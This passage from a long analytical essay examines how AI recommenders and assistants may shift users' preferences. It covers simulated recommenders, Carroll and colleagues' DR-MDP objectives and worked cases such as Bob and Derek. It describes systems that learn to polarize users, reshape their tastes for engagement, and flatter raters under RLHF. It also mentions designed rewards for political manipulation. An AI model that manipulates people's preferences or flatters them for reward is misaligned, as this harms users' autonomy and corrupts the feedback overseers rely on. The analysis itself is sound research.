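Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the manipulative policy with a crude one that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The crude policy earned similar rewards. They see this as another reason to worry, because training kept settling on the manipulative policy even though a safer one did about as well. But the result also supports the forum contributor's doubt. Given enough training on a small problem, Q-learning finds the best policy even if its advantage is slim, but on a noisy real platform such a slim advantage might never affect what the system learns. The comparison is also imperfect because about a third of the crude policy's random recommendations to a left-wing user come from the right and polarize them anyway.

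This can happen without bad intentions, but someone could also manipulate users deliberately. Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, builds on the same idea with rewards designed to encourage a recommender to manipulate political beliefs. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that anyone is doing this now, or even that current systems could.

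### Forecasting and penalizing the drift

Two years before publishing their model of changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to estimate, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users. They tested it on simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle, as are the items of content. An item's value to the user is $u_t^\top x_t$, the cosine of the angle between the taste $u_t$ and the item $x_t$, so it is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

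At each step, the recommender presents a slate, which is a mix of content, and the user picks an item from it. The probability of picking item $x$ from slate $s_t$ is

$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^\top u_t}$$

The first factor is how common the item is in the slate. The second favors items that the user values, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. The researchers made $\beta$ depend on the user's taste, with a peak of 1 at 80° on the circle and a peak of 4 at 270°. Users with tastes near 270° are therefore the most reliable at picking items they like, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

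Users' tastes change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users expect the next slate to resemble the most common content in the current one, and they tend to adopt tastes that such a slate would satisfy. Their tastes initially cluster around 130°.

A real platform has logs of what it showed users and what they picked, but it can't see their tastes or the rule by which those tastes change. The researchers therefore trained their forecasting model on simulated logs of the same kind. From a user's history, the model estimates how likely each taste is at the next step. The choice formula above turns this estimate into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the picks in the logs. They used 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for checking the results.

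To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the model estimates a user's taste, the recommender produces a slate, the model simulates a pick, and both slate and pick are added to the history for the next step. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures. A variant first infers a user's initial taste from their later picks, then simulates how that taste would have developed under a different recommender. On trajectories the model hadn't seen, its estimates were almost as good as calculations that used the true rule.

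The forecasts make it possible to train a recommender on more than engagement. The penalized objective values each item three times:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

The first term is the item's value according to the user's current taste, the second is its value according to the taste they began with, and the third is its value according to the taste they would have now if a recommender had shown them content at random. A recommender that moves users away from the tastes in the second and third terms and then serves the new one scores lower on those terms. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

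The table shows total scores averaged over 1,000 simulated trajectories, with training and scoring based on the true rule. A short-sighted recommender maximizes only the immediate score, and a long-horizon one maximizes the total.

| Value judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
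| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty produced the most engagement by moving users' tastes far from where they began and concentrating them in one region of the circle. Users were better served than under any other recommender when judged by their current tastes, but the content was worth roughly nothing to them by their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction but not as far, so it reduced the problem without removing it.

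The penalty cut long-horizon engagement by about 30%, to slightly less than the short-sighted recommender achieved without a penalty. The improvement in the other two rows isn't surprising, since training rewarded it directly. More surprisingly, the penalized recommender scored higher on users' initial tastes than on their current ones. Their tastes still changed somewhat, and it kept serving the old ones. A person who had outgrown an interest might not want that, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static.

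The penalty also worked when the recommender trained only on the learned model, with the recommender scoring 5.48 on current tastes and 5.61 on initial ones. The model overestimated the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's score on initial tastes, putting it at 1.28 instead of −0.08. But it still ranked the penalized recommender higher, so a developer could use it to choose between the two.

### What "natural" means

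Carroll and colleagues use the random recommender because people also change by themselves, and a penalty on every change would penalize even growing up. They call the changes that occur under it natural preference shifts, and immediately ask, "But what does 'naturally' even mean?" Their ideal answer is how a person's preferences would develop if that person knew all the available content and had full control over the process. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use a random feed as an approximation that at least removes the recommender's choices.

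A random feed still carries other people's influence. In the simulation, users with a random feed drift mostly towards 80° because the researchers put one of the two peaks there. On a real platform, a random feed would reflect what creators had uploaded, and they may already have adapted to the existing recommender. A random feed is also a technology, so using one as a baseline does not settle whether any baseline could be free of technology.

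Krueger and colleagues also put "naturally" in quotation marks, but they give the example of changes that result from good arguments or evidence. This idea can conflict with the random baseline. A recommender that found the one article with a decisive argument would move its reader away from the baseline and be penalized for it. A random feed might change someone's mind through repetition alone, and that change would count as natural.

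The random recommender keeps the person separable in baseline, one of the three kinds of separability, because it gives a usable estimate of what they would otherwise like. It doesn't establish whether their initial, current or hypothetical tastes should have authority. Carroll and colleagues describe adding these three sets of tastes together as hedging their bets.

### What a simulation can show

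In all three simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. On the toy news site, users come to like whatever is at the top of the page. In the political simulation, seeing opposing views polarizes them. In the circle simulation, users' tastes follow their expectations, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose the setup so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. Because the researchers chose these rules, the simulations can't show whether real people change in the same ways, or by how much.

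The simulations can show what a training method does if people behave like the simulated users. Population-based training can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides, and Q-learning can find a three-phase strategy that nobody specified. The simulations also show that a precaution such as making the system short-sighted can fail even in a simple case, which is a reason not to rely on it in complicated ones.

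*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) compares simulations with online experiments. Experiments involve real people, but they are short and limited by what platforms allow, and even large ones have led to opposite conclusions. Simulations can cover long periods and hypothetical systems, but their results depend heavily on modeling choices.

Carroll and colleagues propose learning the rule from real logs, which would remove one of these choices. Researchers would still have to assume the formula that connects tastes with picks. Without such an assumption, they couldn't tell whether a viewer who starts clicking on more cooking videos has come to like them better or has just become less choosy. Carroll and colleagues could compare estimated tastes with true ones on the circle, but nobody could do that for real people.

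Learned simulators of users can also serve the opposite purpose. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders on a model that predicts a user's engagement from their history, and tests them over 10 rounds with simulated users. It describes the model as a useful stand-in for reward, "not an oracle" of human behavior. But such a simulator makes it easy to try many sequences of recommendations, including any that raise engagement only after the user's tastes change. If the simulator represented those changes accurately, noise would be less of an obstacle to exploiting them than the forum contributor supposed.

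### A person as a point

One model represents the simulated user as a point on a circle, another as three probabilities, and a third as a list of ten interests with a loyalty score. All three describe the user separately from the system, because the user's tastes have their own variables. But these users have no reasons for liking anything, no opinion about how their tastes are changing, and no life outside the feed. Users of the toy news site can stop visiting, while those on the circle have to pick something from every slate.

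Even before the first recommendation, the circle also contains every taste a user could ever have. A feed can move someone around it but can't give them anything new to have a view about, whereas the ultrasound scan did so when it made the neck fold a reason for a decision. The models therefore represent the causal claim about technology and leave out Verbeek's claim about reasons. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a "preference" in their model is only whatever explains the next choice, and doesn't capture what someone wants long term.

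### Users who steer their feeds

Real users also know that the feed responds to them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes someone who skips a "guilty pleasure" song to avoid a stream of similar songs later. It cites an experiment in which people did adjust their engagement for such reasons. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), TikTok users have changed whom they follow and what they share to make their feeds fit their identities, using folk theories of how the algorithm works. Of 100 people surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

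Such efforts can have lasting effects, as can any change in behavior that a recommender learns from. In the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform's temporary campaign led to persistent changes in engagement because the recommender learned from the behavior the campaign had changed.

Some users may be trying to protect their tastes as well as their feeds. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and a co-author, 2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to prevent large changes in their "innate preferences". Under some conditions, these users do better with an adaptive policy than with a fixed one, even though they consume less content. Unlike the users on the circle, they have a view about how their tastes should change. But this view depends on the model's assumption that they have innate preferences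 to defend, which a mediation theorist would dispute. A weaker assumption would be enough, since people can defend the tastes they had before joining a platform, wherever those tastes came from.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead users must look for steering the algorithm to be worthwhile. One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The deliberate part of the listener's mind (system 2) decides whether to play a song, while the impulsive part (system 1) determines how long they listen. The singer's songs hold the listener longer, so an algorithm that maximizes engagement recommends them. The listener can skip them to signal a wish for something else, but loses some enjoyment now by doing so.

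Let $r_b$ be the value of calm music to this listener and $r_a$ the smaller value of the singer's songs. If enough other users really do want the tempting content, skipping it pays only for a listener who looks ahead more than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

interactions. With values of 10 and 5, the threshold is 2 interactions. With values of 10 and 8, it is 5, because the closer the tempting option comes to the better one, the less there is to gain from resisting it. Below the threshold, the listener plays the singer's songs every time, and the algorithm "effectively aligns her to its own objective".

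A small button for showing disinterest lowers the threshold, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the values are 10 and 8, the singer's songs keep the listener listening twice as long, and the nuisance of pressing the button counts as 1. By Shirali's formula, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. He applies the same reasoning to chatbots, such as a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress.

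Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that their interests stay fixed during a session. System 2 therefore has authority over system 1 from the start, and the algorithm can waste users' time but can't change what they value. In the simulations of preference change, users' tastes can change but users never try to influence the recommender. A model of someone like Alice, whose assistant soothed her into giving up her diet, would need to include both changing tastes and users' attempts to influence the recommender, because the same interactions that let her steer the assistant could change what she wanted it to do.

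Users' strategic behavior can also distort forecasts based on logs. Carroll and colleagues' forecasting model treats each pick as evidence of the user's current taste, so a listener who skips a favorite song to control their feed would look like one who had stopped liking it.

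## Reward functions that the AI can change

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues designed for recommender systems combined three versions of a user's tastes, because nothing in their model settled which version should count. In their later work on alignment, Carroll and colleagues put that question at the center of a more general model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts, one more than an ordinary MDP:

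$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$ are the same as before. The person's cognitive state $\theta$ is everything in them that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The set $\Theta$ contains the cognitive states that could occur under some policy, and each has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so a single action can change both. In a DR-MDP for the thermostat, a winter at 66°F could move the owner from a cognitive state that rewards 70°F to one that rewards 66°F.

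Each reward function $R_\theta$ scores every possible step, including steps that happen when the person is in a different frame of mind. In the morning, Alice has a view about what her assistant should do if she asks for a burger that night. At night she has a different view about the same event, and the model includes both views.

Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns when $R_\theta$ scores every step. The policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy earns more by that scoring. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to all the cognitive states at once:

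$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ there are some } \theta \in \Theta \text{ and } \pi' \text{ such that } V_\theta(\pi') > V_\theta(\pi)$$

An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so it can't be ambiguous in this sense. A system that talks to someone for years could bring about many different cognitive states in that person, and it would be surprising if the same policy were best under all of them.

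### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in the DR-MDP paper is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state, or keeps him there. His two reward functions are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
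| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stops being one. The case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy for natural Bob is always to do nothing, and the best policy for influenced Bob is always to influence him.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state, the system takes three actions, and Bob scores each action by his preferences at that moment. If the system does nothing, he scores each step 10, for a total of 30. If it influences him, he scores the first step -100, because he is still in his natural state. Once influenced, he scores each of the next two steps 100, which brings the total to 100. With only two steps, influencing him would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20, so influencing him gives the higher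 total only if there are at least three steps.

The totals change if Bob's initial or final self scores all three actions:

| Three actions | Bob at each moment | Initial Bob | Final Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always influence | 100 | −300 | 300 |

The same things happen to Bob in all three columns. In the last column, influenced Bob gives 100 to the first action, which natural Bob hated when it happened. That score is so high that influencing Bob would be the best policy even if there were only one step, by 100 to 10.

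### Eight objectives

To train a system in an ambiguous case, someone has to specify which reward functions count at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this. The last column of the table shows the best policy for Bob, assuming he starts in his natural state and there are at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Often rewards making the person easier to satisfy | Influence |
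| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what earlier selves wanted, so almost any influence can pay | Influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock the person in, or make them miserable for an old goal | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives no credit for growth beyond that, and can still reward influence | Do nothing |
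| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | Rules out helpful influence and may leave little to do | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next action only | Makes the system less capable and still rewards influence that pays at once | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can change the person away from it | Depends on the pick |
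| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction | Do nothing |

Developers rarely choose an objective from such a list. More often, the objective follows from how they collect feedback. Carroll and colleagues match existing methods to objectives only loosely, under assumptions they call idealized. Training a recommender on clicks resembles optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot would also resemble optimizing real-time reward if users rated each answer during the conversation, but it would resemble optimizing final reward if they rated the whole conversation afterwards.

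Standard RLHF resembles either final reward or myopic reward, depending on what counts as a step. If each word or word fragment is a step, it resembles final reward, because the rater judges the answer after reading all of it. If each answer is a step, it resembles myopic reward, because training ignores the rest of the conversation. The training is the same either way, so a developer could run it without having decided which version of the user it serves.

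Real-time, initial and final reward each reflect a natural idea about how to serve someone. ParetoUD is the most serious attempt to avoid choosing among the preferences a person has at different times.

### The person at each moment

Real-time reward looks like simple respect for the person. Whoever lives through a moment evaluates it, and the system maximizes the sum.

Maximizing the sum of real-time rewards can nevertheless go against a preference that the person never loses. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the person's initial reward function gives 5 for inaction and 0 for influence, and influence moves them to one that gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. As an illustration, suppose that an assistant's flattery puts its user in a cheerful mood, in which they rate everything 20 points higher. The user would rather not be flattered in either mood, so the case isn't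 normatively ambiguous. But over three steps, never flattering earns 15, while flattering twice and then stopping earns 0, 20 and 25, a total of 45, so an assistant trained on real-time reward would flatter.

Someone who cares mainly about happiness might accept this result and say that the assistant should cheer people up. But adding the scores assumes that a point means the same in both moods. Likewise, Bob's total of 100 is meaningful only if influenced Bob's 100 and natural Bob's −100 are on the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense, both between two people and for one person at two times.

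A defender of real-time reward could argue that the problem is Bob's scores, and that natural Bob should have scored becoming a conspiracy theorist much lower if it were really so bad. Over three steps, any score below −170 would make doing nothing the better policy. Over ten steps, the score would have to be below −800, because influenced Bob's later satisfaction keeps adding up. Natural Bob would therefore have to adjust his score for a single action to the length of the process, much as a voter misreports a preference to swing an election. Carroll and colleagues point out that influenced Bob could do the same, and the two would keep exaggerating their scores in response to each other forever.

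### The person at the start

Under initial reward, a system can still have an incentive to change a person's preferences, even though the preferences he develops later don't count. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his reward function, the best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he lost interest, to win him back against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his reward function periodically might not help, because by then Bob, having been influenced, would still say he wants to stay as he is.

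They also describe lock-in in a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a robot and a human player make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate and earns 25 points. The player also gets up to one extra point for each onion or plate they deliver, depending on how much they like that job, and doing a job makes them like it more. Delivering one onion moves a player who cares only about plates halfway to caring only about onions. A robot that maximized initial reward would block this player from picking up an onion, even if the onion would increase the team's score, because the player might come to like delivering onions. A robot that maximized real-time reward would instead have an incentive to block the plates until the player learned to enjoy delivering onions, because each soup gives the player three onions to deliver and only one plate.

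In a more realistic example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If developers learned his reward function at the start and then trained the chatbot on long simulated conversations, it could learn to encourage those patterns, even though Charlie might have come to question them.

An AI that maximizes initial reward can also push someone away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. The best policy by initial reward is to get him writing and keep him at it, although from then on Derek would score every step at −10. In similar examples, the best policy stays the same however much the later self suffers.

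The example is adapted from one by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit writes that from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and that this desire was "not conditional on its own persistence", meaning that he wanted to write poetry even if he later stopped wanting to. He then lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry mattered less, and he asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now. He thinks most people would find it hard to believe that it does. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, has doubts about Parfit's case for the view that people have no reason to fulfill desires they no longer care about. In Parfit's original version, nobody pushed him into poetry and poetry didn't make him miserable, so the only question is whether a past desire still gives him a reason to act.

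Parfit uses this case to argue against the Self-interest Theory, according to which a rational person does what is best for their whole life. If that means fulfilling their desires, they must give equal weight to their present and future desires. A young man who expects to adopt ideals he now finds contemptible would then have to give them as much weight as the ideals he holds now. Parfit considers this clearly irrational. For desires that rest on values or ideals, he favors the Present-aim Theory, according to which a rational person acts on the values they hold now.

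Parfit responds to the argument that people's later values should count for more because people grow wiser. He says that anyone who can predict a particular change of mind, and believes it will be an improvement, has in effect already changed their mind. People can also get worse, and he remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections for successive editions of their *Selected Poems*.

Carroll and colleagues consider the Present-aim Theory broadly equivalent to initial reward, perhaps in a version where the system replans at every step from the person's current values. That version would push Derek into poetry, let him stop once he hated it, and then push him into it again as his ambition returned.

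The fit is also imperfect because Parfit mostly discusses what a person should do with their own life, while an assistant acts on someone else's. He says that when deciding what would be best for another person, we should give equal weight to all parts of their life. But it may still be wrong to override what they want now, because that would infringe their autonomy. A good friend can keep these two considerations separate, and help Derek with his poems even while thinking he would be better off as an accountant. A single total score has to trade off what is best for Derek against his autonomy.

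### The person at the end

Final reward relies on the idea that people understand an experience best in retrospect. Since it gives no weight to earlier evaluations, it gives a system the most freedom to change a person into someone who approves of what it did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that final reward helps explain why chatbots trained by RLHF flatter people. A rater evaluates an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can win the rater over, and earn reward, by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

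Judged by final reward, the best policy is to encourage Derek to write until the last step and then stop encouraging him. He gives up poetry, his ambition returns, and he then looks back with satisfaction on a career he hated at the time.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if it makes the people it affects better off, as judged by themselves. In 2019, Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul raised the concern that this test often seems to give the wrong answer when a nudge leads to an experience that changes a person's values, such as becoming a parent. Paul calls these experiences personally transformative. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains that people approve of such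 a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values, which is also the defect in Final Bob's approval.

Paul and Sunstein (2025) write in *As Judged by Themselves* that the criterion is indeterminate for such decisions, since people might be happy whichever way they chose. Someone who has a child may be glad they did, but might have been equally glad not to have one. Final reward would still rank the two lives by how many points the person living each one would give it. Here too, it's doubtful that the points measure the same thing.

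### Giving every self a veto

Pettigrew's alternative, as Carroll and colleagues summarize it, requires people to agree both before and after the nudge that it was beneficial. They generalize this idea from a single nudge to a whole policy. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every possible self considers it at least as good as having the system do nothing:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ \geq\ V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

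Here $V_\theta(\pi)$ is again the policy's expected total reward under $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy that always does nothing. Some policies that pass this test may be worse than they need to be, so ParetoUD also requires that no other passing policy be better for one self and at least as good for all the others.

ParetoUD permits some influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could talk Taylor into either career. Taylor would be glad afterward to have chosen either one, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the assistant encourage either career without favoring one. It also never adds one self's points to another's, so it avoids the comparison that real-time reward depends on.

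But ParetoUD often leaves the AI very little to do. Three rounds of inaction already give natural Bob the highest total he can get, 30, so he vetoes everything else. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for five examples, and in four of them ParetoUD does only what they count as inaction. They suggest that when a domain has no unambiguously good actions, developers should reflect on whether to build the system at all.

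ParetoUD also gives a veto to every self that some policy could produce, including selves that would never exist if the system behaved well. Suppose Alice is happy, both morning and evening, for her assistant to suggest more vegetables. If the assistant could convince her that vegetables are poisonous, that deluded Alice has a reward function too, and her objection is enough to block the suggestions. So the better a system is at changing people, the less ParetoUD may allow it to do. Developers could exclude the selves that only manipulation would produce, but they would need to decide what counts as manipulation, a judgment that ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

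Pettigrew's own theory of personal choice is less strict. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he asks whether people should decide by their current values, their past or future ones, or some mixture. He wrote the book after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says that a person facing such a choice should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values, much like a corporation, and take a weighted average of how good each option is according to each self's values.

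If the evaluations of Bob's different selves are weighted and added together, no self has a veto. If natural Bob had nine-tenths of the weight and influenced Bob one-tenth, three rounds of doing nothing would score −3 and three rounds of influence −240. With equal weights, doing nothing would score −135 and influence 0, so influence would win. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone has a good way to set the weights for decisions that take many steps. If a person reconsidered the weights at every step, even sensible weights could lead to inconsistent plans. They also doubt that weights and values are separate, since natural Bob's −100 presumably already reflects how little he cares about the satisfaction of a future conspiracy theorist.

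### Identical numbers, different verdicts

None of the eight objectives suits every example. Carroll and colleagues argue that adding another objective may not solve this, because the mathematical structure of a DR-MDP may not contain enough information to identify the right policy.

The argument uses a second example with the same structure as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana assigns a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Energized Diana assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, even for times when she is tired. Replacing Diana with Bob, "energized" with "influenced" and "nudge" with "show conspiracy theories" leaves every number and transition the same.

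Many people would still want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. If both verdicts are right, no general rule that uses only the numbers and transitions can produce them both. Any such rule that stops the other system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist also stops the trainer from getting Diana to exercise.

The two verdicts are less clearly opposed than they seem. Carroll and colleagues assume the opposition for the sake of argument, and they acknowledge that nudging Diana could be paternalistic. Their table marks leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. A reader who strongly values autonomy might want both people left alone, and to that reader the examples prove nothing. The argument still works with any pair that has the same structure and clearly opposite verdicts. Such pairs are probably easy to find, because the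 numbers contain so little information.

A more technical objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false, that exercise is good for most people, and that Diana can see what her trainer is doing. If a developer added these facts to the description, the two cases would differ. Carroll and colleagues accept the point but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant for a system that works in open-ended settings. The omitted facts also might not show up as different scores. Natural Bob and tired Diana might each call the AI's action ten times as bad as inaction is good, and there is no common unit to show that one of them means something worse.

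A developer could write a separate objective for each simple case like these two, but a social media company would need a single objective that handles every hobby, holiday and political party its feed might nudge someone towards. *Moral Change or Noise?* describes a related limit on methods for handling unstable feedback. Methods that are robust to noise, for example, help only if a developer already knows that the changes are noise.

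### Turning a DR-MDP back into an MDP

The examples of Bob and Diana show that the model doesn't determine the objective. Once someone has chosen one, the changing reward function is no longer needed. Let $U(\xi)$ be the chosen objective, a rule that gives a total score to each complete history $\xi$ of states, cognitive states and actions. All eight objectives can be written this way. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any DR-MDP and any $U(\xi)$, there is an ordinary MDP, with one fixed reward function, that has the same best policies.

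The proof is short. The new MDP's state contains the entire history so far, including the person's cognitive state at every step. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when it equals $U(\xi)$:

$$\dot{R}(\dot{s}_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} U(\xi) & \text{if } t = H-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every history has the same total reward in the new problem as in the old one, so the policies rank in the same order. In Bob's case with final reward, the history in which the system influences him three times gives rewards of 0, 0 and then 300. With initial reward, the same history gives −300 at the end.

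This partly supports the usual practice in alignment of using a fixed reward function, which is compatible with people who change as long as it can depend on their history. But the reward function in the new MDP is a rule for resolving conflicts between the preferences of natural Bob and influenced Bob, and it comes from whoever wrote $U$ rather than from either Bob.

The same reasoning applies to the common suggestion of treating the person's frame of mind as part of the state and keeping a single reward function that depends on it. A developer who did this would most naturally score each step by the person's frame of mind at that step, which is real-time reward. The method looks neutral only because the alternatives are left unstated.

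### What a person's reward function is

Describing Alice with a DR-MDP requires specifying her reward functions. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given cognitive state as whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning technique would produce if someone used it to learn how the person would evaluate each step in that state.

The DR-MDP uses the term "cognitive state" instead of "preferences" because existing techniques can't cleanly separate what people want from their mistakes and moods. A program that watches a weak chess player may infer that the player is trying to lose, and one that watches a dieter may infer that they prefer the donut. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, but it is debatable whether their preferences have changed. The DR-MDP leaves this question open. Whatever the technique fails to separate from preferences becomes part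 of the reward function, and a change in it counts as a change in reward.

Each cognitive state also combines the four layers of preference that Kanwal and Tran distinguish: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. When Alice orders the burger, she may still think of herself as someone who is getting healthier. A DR-MDP has to combine these layers into a single $R_\theta$, and the result depends on the technique used to question her.

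So the model still describes the principal separately from the assistant, because Alice's cognitive state has its own variable, distinct from the system's actions and the rest of the world. But $R_\theta$ depends partly on the technology used to learn it. Two companies with different techniques could learn different reward functions from Alice at the same time. This is not a dependence on the assistant as long as the technology and the assistant are separate, but often they aren't, since companies commonly learn what users want from their interactions with the product itself.

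A critic might object that this confuses Alice's reward function with an estimate of it, and that the theory should use her true reward function, which captures what she wants all things considered. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, because it would amount to a uniquely correct $U(\xi)$, and their comparison found no good candidate. They also argue that even if it did exist, nobody could access it.

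One way to reach it would be to correct Alice's feedback for all her biases. That requires an accurate model of the biases, and other researchers have shown that behavior alone can't in general reveal both what someone wants and how they fall short of pursuing it. The other way would be to put Alice in a state of mind without biases. Philosophers' descriptions of such a state suggest that it would be hard to reach. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, for example, would have to be omniscient.

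The second reply is more convincing, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If nobody can learn Alice's true reward function, developers can't use it as a target. She might still have one, in which case some of the disagreement between her selves would be error. Mediation theorists would go further and deny that she has a complete set of underlying values to uncover. The DR-MDP works on either view, which is a strength in a model but means that it isn't evidence for the hybridity thesis. Other researchers also easily return to the older picture. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes DR-MDPs approvingly, but counts rewards for actions that go against "true user preferences" as a failure of alignment.

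In practice, the learned reward function may not match any one person's. Developers usually pool feedback from many raters, each in a different frame of mind, and a system that can't tell the raters apart learns a mixture of their preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare training on such a mixture to privileged reward, except that perhaps no real person ever has the privileged evaluations.

### Who chooses the objective

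These results suggest that whoever sets the training objective, normally the developer, decides which of a person's wants count. Training needs a single objective, and the model has no way to settle disagreements between the person's possible selves. The person therefore seems to lose authority over wants they still have.

The developer could let the person choose the objective. Alice tried this when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests. But the Alice who wants fast food can cancel that instruction, and asking which Alice should choose brings back the original question. That problem would go away if her earlier and later selves agreed on how to choose the objective while disagreeing about the food. Evening Alice might admit, even as she orders, that she was right to ask for some resistance. DR-MDPs have trouble representing this agreement because their reward functions score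 the AI's actions and can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this among the model's limitations.

A better answer is that the power to choose isn't the same as authority. An executor who must decide which of two wills is valid has power over the estate, but the decision can be wrong, and the executor's own wishes don't determine which will is valid. Likewise, a developer who trains a system to leave Bob alone can give reasons that don't depend on Bob's reward function or the developer's tastes, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. The formal results show that the DR-MDP doesn't include such reasons, but this doesn't rule them out.

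DR-MDPs give a mixed result under the definition of separability in authority. A standpoint outside the system can still settle which wants count, because the developer's judgment isn't usually a product of the assistant. But that standpoint may not be the principal's own. And if the objective is a side effect of how a company collects ratings, perhaps nobody has judged which wants count.

Carroll and colleagues think developers should model influence anyway. Most systems will affect their users' preferences whether or not anyone intends it, so leaving the effect out of the model doesn't prevent it. They compare this to trying to make a hiring program fair by hiding applicants' race from it, which doesn't work if other data reveal race. They are also cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could learn to make acceptable trade-offs, because people already help friends and patients change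 in acceptable ways without any theory of what is optimal for a changing self.

Carroll and colleagues respond to the worry that their work could help manipulators. They argue that manipulation is already simple, since a company can just reward the outcome it wants, and that their model is meant for the harder problem of avoiding unwanted influence. This is convincing for the notation and the proofs, but less so for what developers would need to apply them. The model assumes that the transition function is known, and Carroll and colleagues sketch how one might learn it by observing many people in different cognitive states. A learned transition function, like the learned simulators of recommender users, would be just as useful for changing people on purpose.

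## Removing the incentive to influence people

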